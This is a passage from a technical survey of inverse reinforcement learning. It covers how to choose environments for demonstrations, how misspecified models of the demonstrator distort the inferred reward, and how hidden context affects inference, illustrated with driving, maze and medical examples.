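The algorithm is greedy, planning only one step ahead, but it loses little by this because an observation never eliminates more volume after other observations than it would have before them. Amin and Singh prove that if the best possible strategy is guaranteed to eliminate a certain volume in $n$ environments, the greedy strategy comes within $\varepsilon$ of that volume in $n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the initial volume. If a shortfall of 1% of the initial volume is acceptable, the greedy strategy needs at most 4.6 times as many environments as the best one.

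The researchers tested greedy maze selection on a 10 × 10 grid where one cell was worth 10, five cells were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner saw the agent's whole policy in each maze. After 25 mazes, the largest error for any cell averaged 0.27 with greedy selection and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. An error of 0.97 is almost enough to confuse a cell worth 1 with an empty one. Greedy selection needed only 16 mazes to match the random method's accuracy. The best result from a single maze, after trying 100 mazes and ten settings of the inference method, had an error of more than 5. Calculating the volumes exactly was impractical, so in each round the learner compared only ten random mazes, using 1,000 sampled rewards.

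Volume gives equal weight to all differences between rewards, including those that hardly affect any decision. Suppose $b$ is between 2/3 and 4, and the menu contains only heavy traffic and a very short stretch of road where overtaking has the feature expectations (0.7, 0.3). On the short stretch, drivers overtake if $b$ is below 7/3, so watching one there would cut the interval in half. Watching one in heavy traffic would cut it at 2, which might eliminate only 40% of it. The greedy algorithm would therefore choose the short stretch, although a wrong decision there loses a tenth as much reward as the same error in heavy traffic.

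### Choosing the environment where the current estimate may cost most

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select environments by the value at stake. The learner has a probability distribution over rewards and looks for the environment in which even its best policy has the highest expected loss:

$$\max_E\ \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(E)-V_R^\pi(E)\big].$$

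Here $V_R^*(E)$ is the highest value that an agent knowing the reward $R$ can achieve in $E$, and $V_R^\pi(E)$ is the value of the learner's policy. If all values of $b$ between 2/3 and 4 are equally likely, the expected loss is 0.8 in heavy traffic and 0.125 on the short stretch, so the learner watches the driver in heavy traffic.

If the maximum is zero, planning for the average reward is optimal in every available environment, and further demonstrations in them are unnecessary. The criterion also steers the learner away from unsolvable mazes, because all policies do equally badly in them and the expected loss is close to zero.

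For small problems, the learner assumes a softmax demonstrator and samples rewards from the Bayesian posterior, multiplying the probabilities of the demonstrations in all environments. For larger problems, it uses Fu and colleagues' adversarial method, with one state reward shared across environments but a separate policy and shaping term for each. This method doesn't give a probability distribution over rewards, so the learner also fits a separate reward to each round's demonstrations and uses these rewards in place of a distribution. It then chooses the environment where a policy trained on the shared reward performs worst when scored by the separate rewards. Differences among the separate rewards reflect unstable training as well as real ambiguity about the reward, and Kleine Buening and colleagues found the adversarial method unstable.

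The learner could place obstacles in a maze with three goals and several patches of lava, and it saw two trajectories per layout. After three layouts, it had located all the goals and most of the lava. Repeated demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Randomly placed obstacles also failed to reveal all three goals, partly because some of the random mazes had no solution.

The larger experiments used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies. Each had 20 environments available for demonstrations and ten others for testing. The environments differed in their walls or in physical properties such as gravity. Every method received 50 trajectories in total. The methods that infer a reward then used it to train a new policy in each test environment. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100.

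| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from selected environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward from random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward from one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Watching the demonstrator in several environments helped in three of the four problems. In the fourth, the maze, it helped only when the learner selected the environments. The learner's selection also beat random choice for the swimmer, but random choice scored slightly higher for the hopper and the half-cheetah, by less than the uncertainty in the results. For the swimmer, the change in dynamics mattered so little that a copied policy still worked and even outscored the demonstrator, so inferring a reward is not always safer than copying the policy.

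### Choosing the environment with the most information left

The regret criterion was proposed without a guarantee on the number of demonstrations needed. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for an entropy-regularised demonstrator whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure how informative an environment is by how sharply the demonstrator's behaviour responds to changes in the weights. This sensitivity is given by $H_P$, the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the weights.

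If a driver makes one softmax choice per drive with $\lambda=1$, the information each drive gives about $b$ is the variance of "close" across the driver's choices. At $b=2$ in light traffic, the driver overtakes 96% of the time, and the variance is 0.23. In heavy traffic, the driver's choices are split between overtaking and staying behind, and the variance is 2.28. One drive in heavy traffic therefore gives about as much information about $b$ as ten in light traffic.

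With several weights, an environment may be informative about some and uninformative about others. Let $H_k$ be the sum of the information from the first $k$ rounds. The information gain of environment $P$ is

$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^TH_Pv}{v^TH_kv},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions in which the menu can reveal anything. The gain is large if $P$ is informative about a combination of weights that the earlier demonstrations say little about. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is reliable, the value gap in $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for all environments. The environment with the highest gain is therefore also the one where the guarantee is weakest, and a demonstration there improves it.

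The gain depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so it has to use its estimate of them. The algorithm therefore starts with a warm-up, trying the environments on the menu in turn until it has some information in every direction. After that it always picks the environment with the highest estimated gain.

With $N$ trajectories in total, the value gap for every environment on the menu is at most of order $d_*d/N$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of directions that the menu can reveal, and $d_*$ is a related number that also depends on how noisy the demonstrations are. The number of environments on the menu affects only the warm-up. If the learner instead takes the environments in turn, the bound grows with that number, because the learner keeps returning to uninformative environments.

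For environments that aren't on the menu, the bound has a second term, which measures how much behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no environment on the menu reveals. More demonstrations cannot reduce this term, which shrinks only if the menu is changed to reveal more of those directions.

Villin and colleagues compared the criteria on random problems with 20 states, five actions, a menu of ten environments and 100 trajectories. In some menus all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while in others several were nearly redundant and a few differed from the rest. The table shows the largest value gap across 1,000 environments not on the menu.

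| Method | Evenly diverse menu | Unevenly diverse menu |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Regret criterion (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Every environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

If the menu is evenly diverse, taking turns is nearly as good as careful selection. Careful selection helps more on uneven menus, where using information gain reduced the gap by about a third. In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, selection without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to match what taking turns achieved with 100. The version without a warm-up did best in both experiments, but the guarantee does not cover it. The required warm-up depends on the unknown reward, so the researchers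 couldn't calculate it and used a third of the trajectories as the warm-up instead.

Selecting environments by information gain also takes less computation. In each round, the regret criterion requires solving a new planning problem for every environment and every earlier estimate, while the learner can compute the information gain using policies it already has. If the learner cannot wait for results between rounds, it can choose all the environments in advance by assuming that all weights are zero, though the information at zero weights may differ from the information at the true weights.

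The information criterion often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal, which contradicts the earlier advice about unsolvable mazes. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard such mazes as a waste of a demonstration, but an entropy-regularised demonstrator who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, and this shows that all the cells within reach are equally rewarding. Which view is right depends on how real people behave when they have nothing to gain. Someone locked in an unsolvable maze might stand still or search for a hidden door, and a learner that expects random wandering would then infer a preference for the cells where that person stood or searched. The experiments used only simulated demonstrators, so they could not show how real people behave.

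### What the learner must know about the new environment

The guarantees make different demands on the learner's knowledge of the environment where it will eventually act:

| Approach | What the guarantee covers | Knowledge of the test environment it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Third-environment test (Rolland and colleagues) | One given environment | Its transitions and discount factor |
| Second principal angle | Any transitions | None |
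| Largest principal angle | Environments similar to one demonstrator's | Its transitions, to calculate the angle |
| Greedy volume reduction (Amin and Singh) | The volume of rewards left, not the value gap | None |
| Regret criterion (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | The menu, if the expected loss reaches zero | That it is on the menu |
| Information gain (Villin and colleagues) | The menu, and other environments with an extra term | That it is on the menu, or its transitions to see whether the extra term is zero |

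For a learner without knowledge of where it will be used, the menu of environments has to represent those it may face later. A car maker could include night driving and snow because it expects its cars to be driven in both. If it leaves out ferries, the demonstrations may give no information about how the driver would want the car to behave on one.

Even with the right reward, a learner that misjudges the new environment plans badly. Suppose it has the driver's correct value, $b=3$, but mistakes heavy traffic for light traffic. It calculates that overtaking is worth $8-6=2$ and pulls out, but the true value is $6-9=-3$. The loss is 3, the same as for a learner that models the traffic correctly but wrongly infers that $b=1$.

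## When the demonstrator is misjudged or knows more than the learner

A learner can misjudge the demonstrator as easily as the environment. All the results so far assume a known rule that turns rewards into behaviour, such as optimal choice or the softmax formula, but real people don't follow any such rule exactly. They put things off, overlook options and stick to habits. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that every model of behaviour will contain some error, and examines whether a slight error can cause a large one in the inferred reward.

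### Goals and biases behind the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) starts from a learner that knows nothing about how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. The paper calls this unknown rule a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the demonstrator's skills and biases. After observing the policy $\pi$, the learner must find a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.

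Every reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy $\pi$, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. A driver who stays behind a lorry may enjoy it, or may hate it and be unable to do anything else. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner has no safe policy. Whatever it does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible in that environment.

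Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then construct three absurd explanations that are nearly as short as possible:

| Planner | Reward | Implied character |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns $\pi$ | Zero everywhere | Has habits but no preferences |
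| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every action in $\pi$, 0 for the others | Likes whatever it does, for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every action in $\pi$, 0 for the others | Dislikes whatever it does |

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to compute $\pi$, so none can be much shorter than a description of $\pi$. These three explanations add only a few lines of code to that description. A sensible explanation also still fits the same behavior if we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner minimize reward instead of maximizing it. The two versions are almost the same length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

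Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because a realistic planner has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A short theory might still explain many biases together, for instance as the best use of limited brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a theory seems extremely hard to apply and would assume that people have roughly the same goals as evolution. Their mirror-image argument does not depend on the conjecture, though it assumes a programming language in which reversing a sign is easy.

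### What more environments can add

When the observer knows the rule by which the demonstrator turns a reward into actions, demonstrations in a second environment can remove the ambiguity about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this need not work when the rule is unknown. If the demonstrator's bias can change freely between environments, then for any reward the observer can assign each environment a planner that produces the behavior seen there, so every reward remains consistent with the demonstrations.

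Observing more environments helps if some part of the bias stays the same across them. Suppose a driver makes softmax choices with $\lambda=1$ and a weight of 1 on "fast", but is reluctant to change lanes, which gives staying behind the lorry a bonus $h$. The log ratio of overtaking to staying behind is then $8-2b-h$ in light traffic and $6-3b-h$ in heavy traffic. If an observer measures 4 and 1, subtracting gives $2+b=3$, so $b=1$ and $h=2$. Ignoring the reluctance would give $b=2$ in light traffic and about 1.7 in heavy traffic. But if the reluctance may vary with the traffic, the measurements also fit $b=0$ with $h$ equal to 4 and 5, or $b=3$ with $h$ equal to −2 and −4.

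Some constant biases cannot be detected in any environment. A driver with $b=1$ who perceives following closely to be three times as bad as it is behaves exactly like an unbiased driver with $b=3$. The mirror-image explanation cannot be ruled out either, because it predicts the same behaviour as the sensible one in every environment.

Even an observer who can calculate $h$ cannot tell from its value whether it is a bias. The driver may truly dislike changing lanes, or he may be lazy and wish he weren't. On a road where overtaking is worth 1 before counting his reluctance, an automated car should stay behind the lorry in the first case and overtake in the second.

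### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often agree when they judge one another's motives and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative and argue that a learner needs some of them because it cannot derive them from behaviour.

One such assumption is that people are close to rational. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting with a softmax planner and then adapting it to a systematically irrational agent. This starting point favours the explanation that people seek a reward over the explanation that they avoid the negated reward. Other researchers, including Evans and colleagues, infer preferences together with a specific bias, such as short-sighted planning. This leaves the learner with fewer unknowns, but a bias missing from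 the model can still distort the inferred reward.

Another possibility is to ask people what they want. If the reluctant driver says that he would rather have overtaken, that is evidence that $h$ is a bias. But answers don't reveal preferences perfectly either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their values change with the order of the questions, and that cultures differ in how they explain the same behaviour. The learner therefore also needs a model of how people answer. Answers are still useful if their errors differ from the errors in behaviour.

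### Which errors leave the reward usable

In practice, a learner assumes a rule that may be only approximately right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the rule are tolerable. Suppose the demonstrator's behaviour comes from the rule $g$ applied to the true reward $R^*$, while the learner assumes the rule $f$. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate ask whether $\hat R$ has the same optimal policies as $R^*$ or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

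| The learner assumes | The demonstrator actually | The inferred reward, in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or entropy-regularised choice | Has a different $\lambda$ | Ranks all policies correctly |
| Softmax choice | Errs in another pattern, but takes the best actions most often | Has the right optimal policies |
| Optimal choice | Deviates from optimality | No guarantee |
| Any of these rules | Has a different discount factor | No guarantee |
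| Any of these rules | Acts under different transition probabilities | No guarantee |

(The second row applies to a demonstrator who expects to act optimally after the present choice. The guarantee for an entropy-regularised demonstrator is narrower.)

A wrong $\lambda$ is harmless if the scale of the reward is free, because it only changes that scale. Suppose a driver with $b=1$ has $\lambda=2$ and the learner assumes $\lambda=1$. If both weights are unknown, the learner infers 0.5 for "fast" and −0.5 for "close", which describes the same preferences. If the weight for "fast" is fixed at 1, no single value of $b$ fits the driver's behavior: the learner infers $b=2.5$ from comparing overtaking with staying behind in light traffic, but about 0.8 from comparing overtaking with pushing through.

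The second row of the table offers less protection than it seems when tasks vary. Suppose the driver with $b=1$ overtakes on 60% of his drives in light traffic, stays behind on 33% and pushes through on 7%, perhaps because pushing through rarely occurs to him. His best option is also his most frequent one, so the learner correctly infers that overtaking is best in light traffic. But under the softmax model, the rarity of pushing through implies a strong dislike of following closely, so with both weights free the learner infers $b\approx3$. In heavy traffic it therefore stays behind the lorry and loses 3.

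### A small error in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a slight error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5 unless actions have no influence on the next state. A distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards, after removing shaping and scale.

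Suppose a patient accepts an unpleasant treatment exactly when it adds at least one pain-free hour to every later day. If each pain-free hour has a reward of 1 and the patient's daily discount factor is 0.99, an extra hour on every later day is worth $0.99/0.01=99$, so the treatment must be as bad as losing 99 pain-free hours. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 calculates $0.98/0.02=49$, about half the correct value, but still predicts the patient's decisions about such treatments perfectly.

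Suppose that another treatment is just as unpleasant but provides 70 extra pain-free hours within the first few days, too soon for discounting to matter much. The learner recommends it, because an error of 0.01 in the discount factor has halved its estimate of the unpleasantness to the equivalent of 49 pain-free hours. The patient loses about 29 hours' worth of reward.

The patient's reward for the first kind of treatment is an example of potential shaping. If $\Phi$ is −100 after treatment and 0 before, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ is −99 for the treatment and 1 for each later day. At the correct discount factor, these amounts cancel and the patient is indifferent. If the discount factor is off by $\delta$, $\delta\Phi(s')$ is left over, which can be arbitrarily large because $\Phi$ can be. The danger is greatest for demonstrators who look far ahead. At a true discount factor of 0.5, assuming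 0.49 would change the estimated penalty for treatment only from 1 to 0.96.

Small errors in the transition probabilities can do similar damage. Behaviour depends on an action's average reward over the possible next states, so a reward function could add 100 after one outcome and subtract 100 after another without changing the average, if the two were equally likely. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, the average changes by 2.

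Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in a softmax demonstrator's choices can reverse the inferred reward. With two options, choosing one 50.25% of the time implies a slight preference for it, and choosing it 49.75% of the time implies the opposite, so a habit that shifts the frequencies by half a percentage point can reverse the conclusion. The true preference may be strong, since a very erratic person with strong preferences would produce the same frequencies.

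These theorems describe worst cases, so a single troublesome pair of rewards rules out a guarantee, even if most rewards cause no problem. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such pairs by restricting the possible rewards, as long as the true reward remains among them. In the patient's case, knowing from another source how unpleasant the treatment is would reveal the error.

### Demonstrators with a known limit on their mistakes

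Instead of modelling how people make mistakes, a learner could assume only a limit on how much the mistakes cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take this approach for several demonstrators who share one reward and one environment. Let $d_k$ list how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each state, discounted over time. If demonstrator $k$ loses at most $\varepsilon_k$ compared with the best policy, the feasible reward set is

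$$\Big\{r:\ \max_{d}\,r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every }k\Big\}.$$

These constraints are linear, so linear programming can handle them in small environments. Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that suboptimal demonstrators can narrow the feasible set, but they assumed that an optimal demonstrator was also available.

A bad driver can still be informative. Suppose one driver overtakes in light traffic and loses at most 1. Then $b$ is between 1/3 and 4.5. A second driver with the same preferences pushes through and loses at most 2. Pushing through is worth $10-5b$ and overtaking $8-2b$, so $b$ is at most 4/3. Even if neither driver is optimal, their choices together show that overtaking is right in heavy traffic, where the switch is at $b=2$.

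The inference is reliable only if the declared limits are correct. If the observer declares that the second driver loses at most 0.5, the upper bound on $b$ falls to 0.83, which excludes a true value of 1. Other values of $b$ still fit, so the observer sees no sign of the mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the declared limits do not exclude any reward they are trying to recover.

They bound how much the truly optimal policy, with frequencies $d^*$, could appear to lose under any reward still in the feasible set. If some weighted mixture of the demonstrators has frequencies $d$ and an average limit $\varepsilon$, this apparent loss is at most $\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon$, where the first term is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. The bound is small when the demonstrators in the mixture lose little on average and together act much like the optimal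 policy, even if each alone acts quite differently.

A further theorem covers demonstrators who are all far from optimal. Let $\tilde r$ be a wrong reward under which $d^*$ appears to lose more than $\delta$. Suppose that under some reward that makes $d^*$ optimal, demonstrator $k$ falls short of $d^*$ by at least $\varepsilon_k-\delta$, and that the shortfall is larger under $\tilde r$. Demonstrator $k$'s total loss under $\tilde r$ is then

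$$\underbrace{\max_d\tilde r\cdot d-\tilde r\cdot d^*}_{>\,\delta}+\underbrace{\tilde r\cdot(d^*-d_k)}_{>\,\varepsilon_k-\delta}>\varepsilon_k,$$

which exceeds the limit and rules out $\tilde r$. If the demonstrators expose every such reward in this way, $d^*$ cannot appear to lose more than $\delta$. The limits have to be tight as well as true, because a very generous limit rules out almost nothing.

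One test used 20 demonstrators crossing a grid with 20 portals, who each knew how to use only one portal. The optimal policy's apparent loss under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum entropy method, which tends to reward whatever the demonstrators do often, the loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, a language model learned to judge chains of arithmetic tool calls from demonstrators who could each use one tool. It ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

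However, the apparent loss differs from the value gap. A constant reward makes the apparent loss zero and is always in the feasible set. To avoid selecting it, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse. Like the limits, this choice is an assumption about who acts well. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild ones and tightening them while monitoring performance, but they acknowledge that a more principled method is needed. Neither experiment tested the rewards in an environment with new transitions.

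### Contexts that only the demonstrator sees

Even a perfectly rational demonstrator can mislead a learner who cannot see the context. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* gives a four-state example in which the learner gets the order of two rewards wrong. Suppose $s_0$ is a driver's home, $s_1$ a coast road, $s_2$ a ring road and $s_3$ the beach. Both roads lead to the beach, except that the coast road leads back home when it is closed further along. The driver prefers the coast road and hears the traffic news, so he takes the coast road whenever it is open and the ring road otherwise, but the learner sees only his trips.

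Suppose the coast road is open on 10% of days. If the learner rewards each state in proportion to how often the driver visits it, the coast road gets 0.1, the ring road 0.9 and the beach 1. On a day with both roads open, the learner would take the ring road, although the driver prefers the coast road.

A learner that plans in the averaged environment makes a subtler error. It believes that the coast road has a 10% chance of leading to the beach on any day. If it assigns the beach a high value, that low chance explains why the driver usually avoids the coast road, even if he prefers it. If it assigns the beach a low value, it must infer that he prefers the ring road. In this example, averaging therefore leaves the driver's preference undetermined. In an experiment with a similar environment, where the preferred route was available in only one of ten cases, a learner that ignored the context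 gave the two routes about the same reward. It then failed to take the preferred route when it was available.

The Bayesian remedy is to calculate, for every candidate reward, how probable the trip would be in each context, and to weight the contexts accordingly. If the coast road was open, choosing it implies

$$r(s_1)>r(s_2),$$

because both roads lead to the beach. If it was closed, choosing the ring road implies

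$$r(s_2)+\gamma r(s_3)>r(s_1)+\gamma r(s_0).$$

Together, the inequalities imply that the beach is worth more than home. None of this depends on how often the coast road is open. In the experiment, a policy trained on the reward inferred this way did as well as one trained on the true reward.

The remedy assumes that the reward is the same in every context and that the learner knows how common each context is and how it changes the transitions. In the experiments, the learner also had the correct formula for inferring the context from a trip, which a real application would have to approximate.

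### Inconsistency, changed goals and missing information

Suppose the learner sees 100 trips, 10 of them on the coast road, and knows that the road is open 10% of the time. If the driver takes the wrong road by mistake on 1% of days, these trips are about 1.8 million times as probable for someone who prefers the coast road as for someone who prefers the ring road. But if the mistake rate is unknown, the learner can't tell a well-informed, consistent driver who prefers the coast road from one who always prefers the ring road and makes a mistake on 10% of days, because both would produce the same trips.

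The order of the trips can suggest a change of mind instead. If the road was closed for 90 days and then open for 10, a model with switching goals will infer that the driver suddenly began to prefer the coast. If the open days were scattered, a clustering method may split the trips into two groups with different goals. In a hospital, a doctor who withholds a drug because of an allergy missing from the records may seem careless, or less concerned about blood pressure than usual.

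A demonstration in a known context can separate these explanations. When the coast road is open, the informed driver takes it 99% of the time and the erratic driver takes it 10% of the time. If the road closes again, a driver who has changed his mind may still try it, while the informed driver returns to the ring road at once.

Even a learner that knows the right reward may first need to look for information the demonstrator already had. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* adapts a classic problem with two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The demonstrator knows where the tiger is and always opens the door with the gold. To the learner, the demonstrator seems to choose at random, and copying this earns −45 on average, before discounting. Listening at the doors gives a reward of −1, so with perfect hearing, a learner that listens first earns about 9.

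The demonstrator never needs to listen, so the demonstrations don't show how large the penalty for listening should be. The designer has to supply a prior over this penalty. If the prior makes the penalty too large, the learner opens a door too soon. If it makes listening as rewarding as finding the gold, the learner keeps listening and never opens a door.
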